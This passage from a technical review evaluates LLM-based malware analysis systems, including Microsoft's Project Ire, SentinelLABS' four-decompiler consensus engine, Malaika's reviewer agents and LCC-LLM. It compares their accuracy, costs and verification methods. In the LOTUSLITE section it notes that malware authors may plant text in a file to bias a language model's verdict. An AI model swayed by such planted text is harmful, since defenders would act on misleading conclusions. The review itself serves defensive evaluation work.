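By the same calculation, roughly 54% of the drivers were malware, almost the same share as in the hard collection, so the mix of malicious and benign files doesn't explain the gap between the two tests. Ire did much worse at recognising malware in the hard collection, which is unsurprising because Microsoft's other tools had already failed on every file in it. The driver collection may also have been easier because its malicious and benign files came from different sources and could differ in ways unrelated to malice. Choi's study of Windows and Linux programs showed how well a simple classifier can do using surface features alone.

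Among the hard files, a malicious verdict from Ire raises the chance that a file is malware from 55% to 89%. If Ire does not flag a file, the chance falls only to about 49%. A team could therefore open the 650 flagged files first, but it could not safely skip the other 3,350. Ire would save the team time only if reading its report and log made each file faster to review, and Microsoft has not published review times or computing costs.

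The precision of 0.89 also depends on the proportion of malware among the files. If Ire had the same detection and false alarm rates on 4,000 files of which only 5% were malware, it would catch 52 of the 200 malicious files and wrongly flag 152 of the 3,800 benign ones. Only about a quarter of its malicious verdicts would be right. The actual rates might well be better, because everyday files are probably easier to judge than the ones in this test. But Microsoft wants Ire to classify files from any source, and most software is harmless, so a 4% false alarm rate would matter far more there than among files already under suspicion.

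### The missing test of the validator

All these scores measure the system as a whole, so they do not show how much the decompilers, the language model, the log or the validator contributed to a correct verdict. An ablation could test the validator by running Ire on the same files with and without it, then counting the false claims the validator flagged, the true claims it flagged by mistake and the verdicts that changed. Microsoft has reported no such test. The validator did catch a false claim in the antivirus killer case, but one example is not enough to estimate how often it catches false claims or wrongly flags true ones.

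The validator could have caused the high precision and low recall on the hard files. A system that discounts every claim it cannot support would raise few false alarms and miss a lot of malware whose purpose is hard to prove. But the same pattern would appear if Ire never examined the harmful code, or examined it without understanding it. Better expert statements might help if the validator is too strict, but they would not help with code that Ire never examined.

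Microsoft also does not explain how it established the correct answers for the hard files. They probably came from the planned expert reviews, but experts can be wrong. Walker recalled several cases in which Ire contradicted an expert and turned out to be right.

### A misleading name in LOTUSLITE

In a newer example, Ire did not make a claim that the file seemed to support. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) describes the analysis of a variant of LOTUSLITE, a backdoor that the security company Acronis had documented. The malware is a Windows library that an apparently normal program loads when it starts. Microsoft's researchers found the file by searching VirusTotal for files that behaved like the one Acronis described. On May 28, only one of 72 antivirus engines flagged it. A week later, seven of 70 did, including Microsoft's.

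The variant's hash was not on Acronis's list of indicators, and many other details differed too, such as the folder it installed itself in and the number it used to mark messages to the attacker's server. A search for Acronis's indicators would have missed it. Ire analyzed the file in a single run, without this background and using only its decompiler-based tools. It described how the malware installed itself, stayed on the machine and exchanged messages with its server, and judged it malicious.

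One function in the file, nf_unRegisterDriver, writes a Run key, a registry entry that makes Windows start a program when the user logs on. Its name, together with other names that refer to NetFilter, instead suggests a driver that intercepts network traffic. Ire noted the names as suspicious but did not claim that the malware intercepted traffic. Microsoft points out that a less thorough agent might have reported interception, and defenders would then have built detection rules for behaviour that might not exist.

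The file also contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda". Acronis had linked LOTUSLITE to the hacking group Mustang Panda with moderate confidence, partly because the malware shared infrastructure with the group's earlier operations. Ire did not attribute the file to anyone. The text could be a leftover from development, a boast or a false trail, and Microsoft's researchers also left the question open. They add that such text can bias a language model's verdict, which gives malware authors a reason to plant it.

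It is unclear how much the validator contributed to this restraint. Microsoft's account does not mention its contribution, and the model may have handled both traps correctly the first time. Ire is meant to decide whether a file is malicious, so it did not need to identify who was responsible. The researchers also chose the file because it resembled known malware, so the case shows what Ire can do but not how often it does it.

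People had to finish Ire's analysis. Acronis had named the function through which its sample starts, but Ire's report did not identify a counterpart in the variant. The name LOTUSLITE does not appear in the report or the log either. The post says at one point that Ire identified the malware family, but later says that the researchers made the match themselves by comparing Ire's report with Acronis's.

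### Errors already in the log

LOTUSLITE also shows where a log check fails. If Ire had relied on the name nf_unRegisterDriver, it might have recorded in its log that the function removes a network driver. The report would then repeat this claim, and the validator would find a matching entry. Comparing the claim with the expert statements would not catch the error either, because malware could plausibly tamper with network drivers. The false claim would pass both comparisons and seem more reliable than before, because a log entry supports it.

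The validator checks the final report against the evidence log, so it can miss errors that were already in the log because the decompiler reconstructed the code wrongly or the model summarised it wrongly. A validator could reread the decompiled code and notice that the function only writes to the registry, but only if the log keeps that code beside each summary. Help Net Security describes the entries as summaries of the analyses, while Microsoft calls the log detailed without specifying how much raw tool output it holds. MalEval's judge had a similar weakness, because it compared claims with summaries that the tested model had written.

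Even a log with the full decompiled code would preserve the decompiler's mistakes. The expert statements can sometimes expose these mistakes, as they did with the interrupts, when the resulting interpretation conflicts with what experts know. They are less useful when a mistake makes the program appear to do something ordinary for malware. Someone has to check the program itself to catch that kind of error.

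Like any check on written claims, comparing a report with the log cannot catch omissions. Ire's reports on some of the roughly 1,640 pieces of malware it missed may have been accurate about everything they covered. An analyst could at least identify the functions Ire did not examine by comparing those in the log with all the functions in the program.

### Plans for Microsoft Defender

Microsoft said in August 2025 that its Defender organisation would use the prototype, as Binary Analyzer, to detect threats and classify software. A year later, Microsoft still wrote on its project page that Ire "will ship as Binary Analyzer". The page included the 2025 precision and recall for Windows drivers but not the weaker results on the hard files.

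Microsoft reports that Ire wrote a case against a sample from an advanced persistent threat (a skilled and usually well-funded attacker), with evidence strong enough to justify blocking the file automatically. Defender has since blocked it. When blocking is automatic, a false claim can affect users before any analyst opens the log. For the hard files, Microsoft suggested only that the results showed potential for future deployment. After the driver test, it envisioned Ire working alongside expert reviewers.

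## SentinelLABS: making four analysis tools check one another

Project Ire's validator checks a report against the log, so it can miss a decompiler error that is already in the log. Opening the same file in a different tool may expose the error. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* (2026) describes a system that SentinelLABS built on this idea to analyze macOS malware.

The article opens with a common failure. Someone pastes a decompiler's output into a chatbot, asks what the program does, and gets a confident, tidy report. When a reviewer looks up the addresses, half the cited functions are wrong, several "capabilities" are unused code from the compiler's standard library, and the attacker's server address has an extra character. SentinelOne attributes these errors mostly to the input data, since a model that treats a garbled text string as correct will repeat it.

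### Two rounds and a report

A full analysis takes nine model runs: one orchestrator agent directs the work, seven runs examine the file, and one drafts the report. The orchestrator and the report writer used Claude Opus 4.6, and the other seven used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the first round, four agents work one after another, each with its own tool, in this order: radare2 (a free disassembler), Ghidra, Binary Ninja (a commercial disassembler and decompiler) and IDA Pro. Each agent reads its tool's output, verifies or rejects the claims made so far and adds its own. It is instructed to act as a "highly skeptical peer". For example, if the radare2 agent reports a decryption loop but Ghidra's decompiler shows that the code is routine text-string setup added by the compiler, the Ghidra agent must formally reject the claim and give its reason.

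The IDA Pro agent goes last, so no other agent reviews its new claims in this round. In the second round, which SentinelOne calls "the Gauntlet", the Ghidra agent reviews IDA Pro's claims, the Binary Ninja agent reviews Ghidra's, and the IDA Pro agent makes the final ruling. Radare2 appears not to run in this round, since there are seven runs in total. A claim reaches the report only if it survives the review or has irrefutable evidence.

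The report writer then attaches a code address and a snippet of decompiled code to every capability, so an analyst can quickly compare the claim with the code. Because decompilers can be wrong, an analyst who has doubts should open the address in a second tool instead of rereading the snippet.

### The shared record

The agents pass their findings along in a document called the Shared Context, which has separate tables for verified capabilities, claims flagged for review and rejected claims. Every finding is labeled AGREE or DISAGREE, except in the radare2 agent's first pass, when there is nothing to compare. Each rejected claim also includes the name of the tool that led to the rejection and the reason.

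The first full run, on an old sample of the malware SysJoker, shows how the record works. The radare2 output gave a path on the attacker's server as /api/req_res. Ghidra found /api/req/res in the program's data. After the Ghidra agent's turn, the record would have looked roughly like this (the middle row is invented):

| Table | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verified capabilities | The program contacts /api/req/res | Ghidra's output has this exact text in the data segment |
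| Flagged for review | A function decrypts the program's settings | Present in radare2's output, unclear in Ghidra's |
| Rejected claims | The program contacts /api/req_res | Ghidra: radare2 garbled the text |

The difference is one character, but a defender who searched network logs for the version with the underscore would find nothing. This dispute is unusually easy to settle because a file stores an underscore as the byte 5F and a slash as 2F, so anyone who looks at the raw bytes can see which is right.

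In early tests, SentinelOne left the format of the record to the model, which produced a different one for each handoff. The orchestrator had trouble merging the results until SentinelOne set a fixed format. The record stays in the orchestrator's conversation, and the agents never write it to disk during the analysis, so a team that wants to audit the rejections later would need to save it.

### False claims removed, a true one kept

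Another false claim was that the attacker's server had an address on Tor, a network that hides the location of servers. An agent had mistaken ordinary text in a program written in the language Go for a Tor address. The Go compiler adds supporting code, called the runtime, to every program, along with a lot of text that the malware's author never wrote. The second round rejected the claim. Otherwise, the report would have told defenders to look for Tor traffic, even though this text was no evidence that the malware used Tor.

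In a third case, an agent reported that the malware accepted a "download" command. The word appeared only in Binary Ninja's intermediate language, a form of the code partway between processor instructions and readable source. The reviewers found two command types in the program, "exe" and "cmd", and rejected "download" as an artifact of the decompiler.

With WizardUpdate, by contrast, the second look kept a correct finding that three of the four agents had missed. The malware's author had hidden some strings with XOR, a simple operation that scrambles each byte with a key, and at first only the Ghidra agent found them. A majority vote would have rejected this true finding three to one. Instead, the orchestrator asked the other agents whether the Ghidra agent was right or hallucinating, and they confirmed the strings.

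These examples come from a small set of samples. SentinelOne lists four files: SysJoker, WizardUpdate, FinderRAT and a Go program that steals information. The hash printed for FinderRAT has 39 characters, one fewer than the other three, so readers can't use it to look up the file. The company does not report how many false claims the agents made, how many of those the reviewers caught, or how many true claims the reviewers rejected. It also does not compare the finished reports with reports from a single tool. SysJoker was a sensible first test because human analysts had already described it, but the models may have seen those descriptions in training.

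### Why a second tool helps

Independent measurements give better reason to expect one tool to expose another's mistakes. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) counted the errors four disassemblers made on standard test programs, and their rankings changed from program to program. In one build of a Perl interpreter, Ghidra made 7,016 errors and radare2 made nine. In a network simulator, IDA made 3,542, radare2 made 431, and Ghidra and angr made none. In a climate model, Ghidra made 3,333 and IDA made none. IDA also skipped one stretch of instructions that the other three decoded correctly, including radare2, which was generally the weakest of the four.

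Decompilers also introduce errors. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites a 2024 study that flagged 4,515 of roughly 93,000 functions, about 5%, as wrongly decompiled by Ghidra. The study also found 17 previously unreported decompiler bugs.

Even correct output can be hard to read. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had the same model look for bugs with three different tools. Across 3,873 functions that all three tools decompiled in full, IDA Pro supplied a name for 14% of the accesses to fixed positions in a data structure, Binary Ninja for 9% and Ghidra for 2%. The rest were mostly bare numbers, which are harder to interpret. The model found an average of 70 distinct bugs per run with Ghidra, 85 with IDA Pro and 87 with Binary Ninja. Halfway through the budget, the averages were 46 with Ghidra, 46 with IDA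 Pro and 41 with Binary Ninja, so the advantage over Ghidra appeared only in the second half.

*Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (Efe and Raina, 2026) directly tested whether models classify malware better with two decompilers than with one. Efe and Raina compiled 50 malicious and 50 benign programs, ran each through Ghidra and RetDec, another free decompiler, and asked models whether each program was malicious. The table gives F1 scores for detecting malware.

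| Model | Ghidra only | RetDec only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 73.4% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 35B | 79.5% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 90.3% | 85.4% |

Most of the gain came from recall, because the models missed less malware when they could see both versions. The second decompiler may not explain all of the gain, since the prompt for two versions also told the model to call a program malicious if either one gave convincing evidence, which by itself would raise recall. When Efe and Raina gave Flash-Lite a list of typical malicious behaviours, it scored 88.9% with Ghidra alone and 90.1% with RetDec alone, but 85.1% with both.

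Unlike SentinelLABS's system, the experiment measured verdicts rather than claims and showed one model both decompilers' code. SentinelLABS's agents each read one tool's output and see only claims and reasons from the others. Efe and Raina also tried a setup closer to that, in which the model gave a separate verdict on each version and saw both together only if the verdicts differed. Four of the five models in the main test scored lower that way than when they saw both versions from the start. The samples in the experiment were also unpacked fragments of programs, which are easier to decompile than much real malware.

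### Four agents, one model

A second tool can help catch an extraction error because it uses different code to parse the same file. It may not catch an error of interpretation. All four tools could correctly show the two interrupts that Ire mistook for anti-debugging, and four agents running Sonnet 4.6 could still all make the same mistake about their purpose. Using different models wouldn't make the errors fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

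The agents also see one another's conclusions. SentinelOne chose this so that evidence would build up from one agent to the next instead of producing separate votes. This worked well for WizardUpdate, where three agents would not have looked for the hidden strings unprompted. But an agent that reads "this function decrypts the settings" before it reads the function may find what it expects. Agreement from the next two agents is then weaker evidence than it seems. Having each agent write down its findings before it saw the record would keep the first opinions separate, but it would require another round to compare them.

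The instruction to be sceptical can also lead reviewers to reject true claims. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of the others, and one rejection is enough to remove a claim. Three reviewers check each claim from the radare2 agent in the first round, so a true claim has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of being removed in that round. The second round may restore some of these claims. To measure how often the agents reject true claims and accept false ones, a team could plant known examples of both in the record and count how many of each are rejected.

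SentinelLABS had already varied the tools, and it later varied the models too. Its fast16 test used only IDA Pro, but the group then put the best result through "an extensive adversarial refinement process" with several models, according to the article that Red Sky Alliance republished. It still did not call the result perfect. Using more decompilers might not have corrected the earlier models' rootkit mistake.

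### Fixed scripts or interactive queries

To give an agent information from tools like IDA Pro and Ghidra, SentinelLABS wrote a short "bridge script" for each tool. The script runs the tool without its usual interface and saves all the strings, imported functions, cross-references and function signatures to a text file. The script for IDA Pro is 40 lines long. SentinelLABS decided against using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. Through an MCP server, the agent could have made one request after another, such as asking for a function's decompiled code and then for the other functions that call it.

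SentinelOne's first reason is delay, since the model has to process each result before choosing its next query. The company estimates that a typical function-level analysis takes 15 to 50 queries. If all seven runs needed that many, the total would be between 105 and 350. The second reason, which bears more directly on errors, is that an agent that chooses its own queries will leave some out. If it never searches for where the program uses a certain cryptographic constant, it may never find the decryption routine. A script extracts the same categories of data from every file.

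The agent can no longer follow a lead by asking the tool for something that the script's author left out. Even if the script extracts everything, the model may not take it all in. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) points out that decompiled code quickly reaches the limit on how much text a model can consider at once. The usual remedy is to split the code into pieces, but then the model may read a function without the variables and calls that explain it. A script that worked for a small macOS program could produce an unmanageable file for one with tens of thousands of functions.

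Interactive tools can also omit data. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that used GhidraMCP, a public tool that connects Ghidra to language models. The agent could request decompiled code and call graphs but not the raw bytes at an address, and some extractions failed until the researchers added a function for reading them. An agent would need those raw bytes to settle the dispute over SysJoker's underscore.

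A system can also combine the two approaches, as Sava and colleagues do with their fixed ranking and exploring agent. *Malaika* gives the model more freedom, with tools that summarise a function, list its callers or describe the class it belongs to, and the model keeps asking until it has enough support for a behaviour. The cost of asking is also falling. Hex-Rays, the company behind IDA Pro, now offers its own free MCP server with a "Code Mode" that it says cuts token use by about 20%. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and providers charge for it.)

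SentinelOne did not run the two designs on the same files, so its preference is based on argument rather than measurement. The argument is strongest for a first pass over many files, where a predictable minimum matters. For a disputed claim, I expect a targeted question to be more useful than another copy of the full output.

### The empty file

The bridge scripts had a serious bug of their own. At first they printed "Analysis complete" even when the tool had failed. If IDA Pro could not open a file, its agent received an empty text file, tried to interpret it and produced nonsensical findings.

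A program returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and any number other than zero normally signals a failure. When a tool fails, the corrected scripts stop with an error message and pass on its exit code, so the orchestrator can detect the failure. However, a tool can still return zero when its output is missing half the program. Comparing the number of functions each tool recovered would be an easy extra check, though some variation is normal.

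Leaving this problem to the other agents would be risky. They might reject the invented findings, but a reviewing agent with an empty file might also reject a true claim because it finds no trace of the claim in its own output.

Other failures came from the surrounding software. A browser glitch submitted the same request three times. The extra load hit the model provider's usage limits, and the orchestrator fell back to a secondary model mid-run. In another test, the report writer stopped without warning. The orchestrator still had the shared record and could start a replacement, but only after a person pointed out that no report had arrived. A finished report should therefore list which tools and models completed their work, because a claim that four tools agreed is unreliable if one of them never opened the file.

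### The price of four opinions

A first-round agent can use more than 100,000 tokens when it loads a full IDA Pro disassembly. In the second round, the Binary Ninja agent used about 44,000. If all four first-round agents used 100,000 tokens and all three second-round reviewers used 44,000, the total would be 532,000, excluding the orchestrator and the report writer. The second round would account for about a quarter of that.

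The reviewers need less compute because they read the shared record and the contested claims instead of the raw disassembly. This weakens the check, because a reviewer that relies on the record has the same blind spot as Ire's validator. For important claims, such as a server address that defenders plan to block, it would be worth the extra compute to have the reviewer check the tool's output.

Using the stronger model for the orchestrator and the report writer cost roughly 30–50% more than using the cheaper model throughout. SentinelOne says this improved quality disproportionately, because the stronger model was better at detecting contradictions between agents and keeping to the report format, but it gives no scores for either version. Prompt caching can reduce the cost, because the provider charges less for text the model has already processed. SentinelOne cites Anthropic's figure of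 up to 90% off input costs for long prompts. But each tool's output is different, so every agent must load its own file at full price at least once. Licences for IDA Pro and Binary Ninja cost extra.

SentinelOne did not measure analyst time, which could easily matter more than the tokens. It is also unclear how much a team would gain from using four tools with a current model. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) introduced a reverse-engineering test built from private programs. In August, the best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5% of the test's 262 program files. By October, *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) was relaying OpenAI's figures of 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.9% for Sol. Sol's higher score than in August suggests a different test setup. Models that strong may recognise more decompiler mistakes without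 help. They could also make better use of a second tool when there is a specific reason to doubt the first, which would cost far less than running all four on every file.

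## Malaika: measuring what a reviewer agent adds

SentinelLABS did not report running its system without the reviewing agents, so its examples don't show how many errors the reviewers removed overall or whether they justified the extra tokens they used. *Malaika* reports this comparison for a different system, also called Malaika, which analyses Android apps and labels their behaviour with ATT&CK techniques. Four researchers at University College London, all of whom had also worked on MalEval, presented it in July 2026. They ran it with and without its reviewer agent on the same apps and counted the correct and incorrect labels.

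### From hypothesis to accepted finding

Malaika starts by finding the app's reachable functions, much as MalEval's script does, and marks those that make a sensitive system call or contain suspicious text. It puts the functions with the most of these signals first.

Up to five pairs of agents then work in parallel, each pair on one function. In each pair, an Explorer proposes what the function is doing and collects evidence by requesting lists of callers and summaries of functions and classes. A Reviewer checks whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning fits the code. It either accepts the finding or sends it back to the Explorer with feedback for further work. Once the Reviewers have accepted five findings of malicious behavior, Malaika cancels the remaining work. A Summarizer writes the report from the accepted findings only.

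One real app shows why the Explorer needs to look beyond a single function. A function in the app reads each incoming text message, packs the sender and the text into a request, and puts the request in a queue. The app sends the message over the internet only when Android processes the queue later, so no chain of direct calls links the function that reads the message to the code that sends it. If an Explorer saw only the first function and reported that the app steals text messages, a good Reviewer would send the finding back, because nothing yet shows that the messages leave the phone. The Explorer could then look for the code that handles the queue.

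When the Explorer has identified a concrete behaviour in the code, it can search a copy of the mobile ATT&CK catalogue. The search returns the ten closest techniques with their descriptions, and the Explorer may use one only if it matches what the code does. The Reviewer rejects technique labels that did not come from the search or are not supported by observed behaviour. The Summarizer may not add any labels.

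The Reviewer shares a weakness with Ire's validator. Malaika gives the code tools to the Explorer, and the Reviewer audits what the Explorer hands over, so the Reviewer may miss a mistake in the model-written function summaries.

### What the Reviewer changed

The test used 20 apps from malware families with documented ATT&CK techniques. A label counted as true only if it was among the techniques documented for that app's family. Every version in the table used the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and the figures are averages over three runs.

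| Version | True labels | False labels | Precision | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Malaika | 75 | 37 | 67.6% | $0.33 |
| Without the Reviewer | 78 | 40 | 65.0% | $0.17 |
| Without the static-analysis tools | 42 | 121 | 27.9% | $0.12 |
| Without the ATT&CK lookup | 45 | 97 | 31.7% | $0.19 |
| Single agent, same tools and lookup | 44 | 22 | 66.8% | $0.13 |

The Reviewer cost an extra $0.16 per app, or $3.20 for all 20. With it, the reports contained three fewer false labels, at about $1.07 each, but also three fewer true labels.

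The Reviewer had a net catch rate of 3 in 40 (7.5%) and a net wrongful rejection rate of 3 in 78 (3.8%). The share of labels that were false therefore fell only slightly, from 33.9% to 33.0%. The precision in the table rises by more, 2.6 percentage points, because *Malaika* calculates it for each app and then averages the results, so an app with two labels counts as much as one with twelve.

The differences in the counts are within the variation between runs. The standard deviations were 2 false labels and 5 true labels with the Reviewer, and 5 false labels and 2 true labels without it. The averaged precision varies less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.1 points, so its rise of 2.6 points is probably more than noise. But repeating the runs doesn't show how the result would change with a different set of 20 apps.

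These rates are also net figures, and the Reviewer may have rejected far more than six labels. Malaika continues until it has five accepted findings or runs out of functions to examine, so after a rejection it can move on to another function and produce new labels, true or false. The totals could therefore stay similar even if the Reviewer rejected many findings. This extra analysis would also help explain why Malaika used 1.32 million tokens per app with the Reviewer and 0.70 million without it. Some of the additional tokens probably went to Explorers redoing their work rather than to the Reviewer.

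The Reviewer's effect was also small on the full MalEval collection. Malaika cleared 24 of the 25 benign apps with the Reviewer and 23 without it. The score for matching the behaviours in expert reports was 69.4% with the Reviewer and 68.8% without. Neither version put any rootkit in the right category.

At about a dollar per false label, the Reviewer is still cheaper than an analyst's time. If an analyst costs $60 an hour (an invented figure) and needs three minutes to reject a false label, each one costs $3, so the Reviewer would save $1.93. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the true label that is lost with it, because missing a technique during a real incident could easily cost more than the Reviewer saves.

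### Better evidence was cheaper than review

The other rows of the table show much larger effects. Without the static-analysis tools, the agents had to browse the decompiled files as an ordinary coding assistant would. False labels more than tripled to 121, and true labels fell to 42. The model relied on permissions, suspicious text and isolated functions, but often failed to connect them.

Without the ATT&CK lookup, the model assigned techniques from memory and produced 97 false labels. Some described real behaviour too broadly or as more serious than the code supported. Others used technique numbers that were out of date or had never existed.

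The same arithmetic gives a price for each part:

| Part | Added cost for 20 apps | False labels avoided | Cost per false label | Change in true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | $3.20 | 3 | $1.07 | −3 |
| Static-analysis tools | $4.20 | 84 | $0.05 | +33 |
| ATT&CK lookup | $2.80 | 60 | $0.05 | +30 |

The tools and the lookup removed false labels for about a twentieth of the Reviewer's price, and they also added true labels. The versions without them apparently kept the Reviewer, but it let through about 100 false labels in each. An agent that reviews an argument can't do much if the evidence it is given is poor.

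The single agent, a harder comparison for the whole design, had the same tools and lookup but did all the work itself. Its precision was nearly the same as the full system's at 40% of the cost, but it found far fewer techniques. *Malaika* attributes this to the agent stopping at shallow observations or dropping leads too early. Dividing the work between agents therefore seems to have mainly improved coverage, even though the Reviewer was there to improve reliability.

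### Coverage or precision

The researchers also gave the 20 apps to general-purpose coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, found more than twice as many true labels as Malaika, but also about three times as many false ones.

| System | Model | True labels | False labels | Precision | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 | 67.6% | $0.33 |
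| Malaika | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 57 | 42.1% | $1.67 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | 59.0% | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, with malware instructions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 209 | 15.7% | $0.42 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 56 | 41 | 56.2% | $0.96 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46 | 171 | 19.7% | $0.34 |

At three minutes per label, an analyst would need 5.6 hours to check all of Malaika's labels for the 20 apps and almost 13.5 hours to check Claude Code's. The time per true label is similar, at about 4.5 minutes for Malaika and 5.1 for Claude Code. A team that plans to read every finding, perhaps because it is investigating a break-in, would get 84 more true labels from Claude Code, with $24 more in computing costs and nearly eight more hours of reading. Malaika is better for a team that feeds the labels straight into a threat database, because nobody would remove Claude Code's 110 false labels. About a third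 of Malaika's labels would still be false by this measure.

Malaika produces few false labels, but its coverage is also low. Its average recall was 25%, compared with 51% for Claude Code. This may be partly because Malaika stops after five accepted findings. The researchers set that limit before the evaluation and did not test others.

*Malaika* argues that the system around a model matters as much as the model, and the DeepSeek rows support this. The same model produced 37 false labels in Malaika and 171 or 209 in the general-purpose agents. The GPT-5.4 rows support the argument less well, because with that model Malaika found slightly more true labels than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but had lower precision and cost 74% more. A structure that helps one model may not help another, so the Reviewer's measured effect is best read as a result for DeepSeek-V3.2.

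The study did not add a reviewer to Claude Code. Claude Code produced 110 false labels, so a reviewer there would have had many more to remove than the one in Malaika. Detailed written instructions for analysing Android malware did not reduce the false labels. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with them, producing 157 true labels and 119 false ones.

### When a "false" label is true

All these counts depend on lists of techniques for whole malware families, even though members of a family can behave differently. A correct label counts as false if no report on the family mentions the technique, and a wrong label counts as true if the technique is on the family's list but the app doesn't use it.

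The researchers examined one app closely to see how much this matters. It is spyware from the GolfSpy family that poses as a prayer app. Claude Code, with the extra instructions, reported eight true labels and nine false ones, while Malaika reported eight true and three false. When the researchers compared the "false" labels with the code, they found that three of Claude Code's nine described real behaviour, including the disguise as a prayer app. One of Malaika's three, for running background services on a schedule, was also correct. Counting these labels as true raises Claude Code's precision on this app from 47% to 65% and Malaika's from 73% to 82%.

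Most of Claude Code's remaining errors were claims that went beyond the evidence. For example, it mistook lightly scrambled text for an encrypted channel, and it concluded from a request for access to contacts and the camera that the app gained administrator powers. It also cited a technique number that doesn't exist, which a simple lookup would have caught.

The two mistakes in Malaika's report show more about the Reviewer, because it had accepted both. In one, Malaika reported that the app captured what users typed into a fake screen. The only evidence was that the app asked for permission to draw over other apps, and the researchers found no code that captured input. In the other, it reported that the app ran system commands, although the code only chose between actions built into the app. *Malaika* warns that a permission does not prove abuse, so the first claim is the kind a Reviewer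 should send back.

One app is too few to estimate an error rate for the other 19. But if a third of Malaika's 37 false labels were really true, as with this app, the reference lists would be wrong about roughly 12 of them, four times the difference the Reviewer made. The three true labels that disappeared when the Reviewer was added are just as uncertain, because it may have rightly rejected techniques that a family uses but those apps did not. Settling this would require an expert to label each app by hand, which the researchers considered too much work for this study.

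### Three runs of the same app

A report that changes every time the system runs is hard to trust, so the researchers compared the labels from the three runs. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of labels that two runs do not have in common:

distance = 1 − (labels in both runs ÷ labels in either run)

If two runs each report four labels and share three of them, they report five different labels in all, and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 40%. Malaika's average was 39%, even though the researchers set the model to vary its output as little as possible. Codex with GPT-5.4 reached 80%, so its runs had few labels in common.

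The Reviewer did little to make the runs more consistent. Without it, the overall distance between runs was 40%. For true labels alone, the distance was slightly lower without the Reviewer (31%) than with it (35%). Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had an overall distance of 42% but the lowest distance for true labels, 27%. It found many of the same techniques in each run, while its mistakes varied more.

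That pattern suggests that a team could use repeated runs to find doubtful labels, since a label that appears in only one of three runs deserves more suspicion than one that appears in all three. Running Malaika three times would cost about a dollar per app. The study does not report how much precision a team would gain by dropping the labels that appeared only once.

Agreement between runs is a limited check, because every run starts from the same decompiled code and instructions. A system that treated every overlay permission as proof of a fake login screen would repeat that error each time and score perfectly for consistency. A system could also be consistent by leaving things out. *Malaika* gives the example of Codex with GPT-5.4, whose summaries were the most similar in meaning of any system's but whose recall was only 19%.

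### Chain-of-Verification in LCC-LLM

*LCC-LLM* gives a clear example of a consistent error. The researchers, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, trained a model to analyse Windows programs. When they asked it to name a program's malware family, it kept answering "classification", and its accuracy on that task was 0%.

Instead of using a separate reviewer, the system relies partly on Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its own draft. The method has four steps:

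1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions from the source data.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

For instance, if a draft includes the claim that a program contacts a certain domain, the model might generate a question about whether that domain appears in the program's text strings. If it doesn't, the model should drop the claim from the final version. The check is useful only if the same model that made the mistake generates the right question and reads the data correctly.

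*LCC-LLM* checks indicators after the model has written its answer. A program extracts items such as IP addresses, web addresses, file hashes and ATT&CK numbers, then marks each one "verified", "valid-unverified" or "invalid". The middle category is important because a model can invent an address that has a valid format. Strong models tend to make that kind of mistake, as Kim and colleagues found with malicious scripts. An analyst who sees the "valid-unverified" label knows to look for the address in the sample before blocking it.

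It is less clear what "verified" means. In the published algorithm, the validation step takes only the indicator as input, not the record of what the tools found in the sample. If the code works that way, it could confirm that an address is known to be malicious without showing that the sample uses it, so a real address from another attack might pass.

The answer also receives a quality score with five parts: information density, structural completeness, repetition, length and agreement with the evidence. The system accepts an answer with a high score and sends one with a middling score back to the model with feedback. If the score is low, it builds a new answer from a template. Only agreement with the evidence concerns truth, so if all five parts had equal weight, a report that the evidence didn't support could still score 80%.

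This matters for the study's most striking result, a "10/10 structured analysis pass rate" on real malware samples. The abstract says those analyses produced graphs of the code, ATT&CK mappings, detection advice and finished reports. An analysis can include all of these and still be wrong, so the pass rate seems to measure structure more than accuracy. The sample is also small. A system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.

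The study's tests show how inaccurate a well-structured answer can be. One score measured how closely the general meaning of the model's answers matched reference answers, and another counted exact matches.

| Task | Similarity in meaning | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming ATT&CK techniques | 0.761 | Precision 52.6%, recall 35.7% |
| Naming the malware family | 0.655 | 0% correct |
| Naming the type of vulnerability | 0.506 | F1 score of 0 |

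*LCC-LLM* acknowledges that a convincing, well-organised analysis can contain the wrong label. Its main evaluation does not compare the system with and without Chain-of-Verification, so it has no equivalent of Malaika's figure for what it took to remove each false label. The model had learned to write out its reasoning and checks before answering, so in the more complex tests it often reached its length limit before finishing the report.

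### Celebi: looking for doubt inside the model

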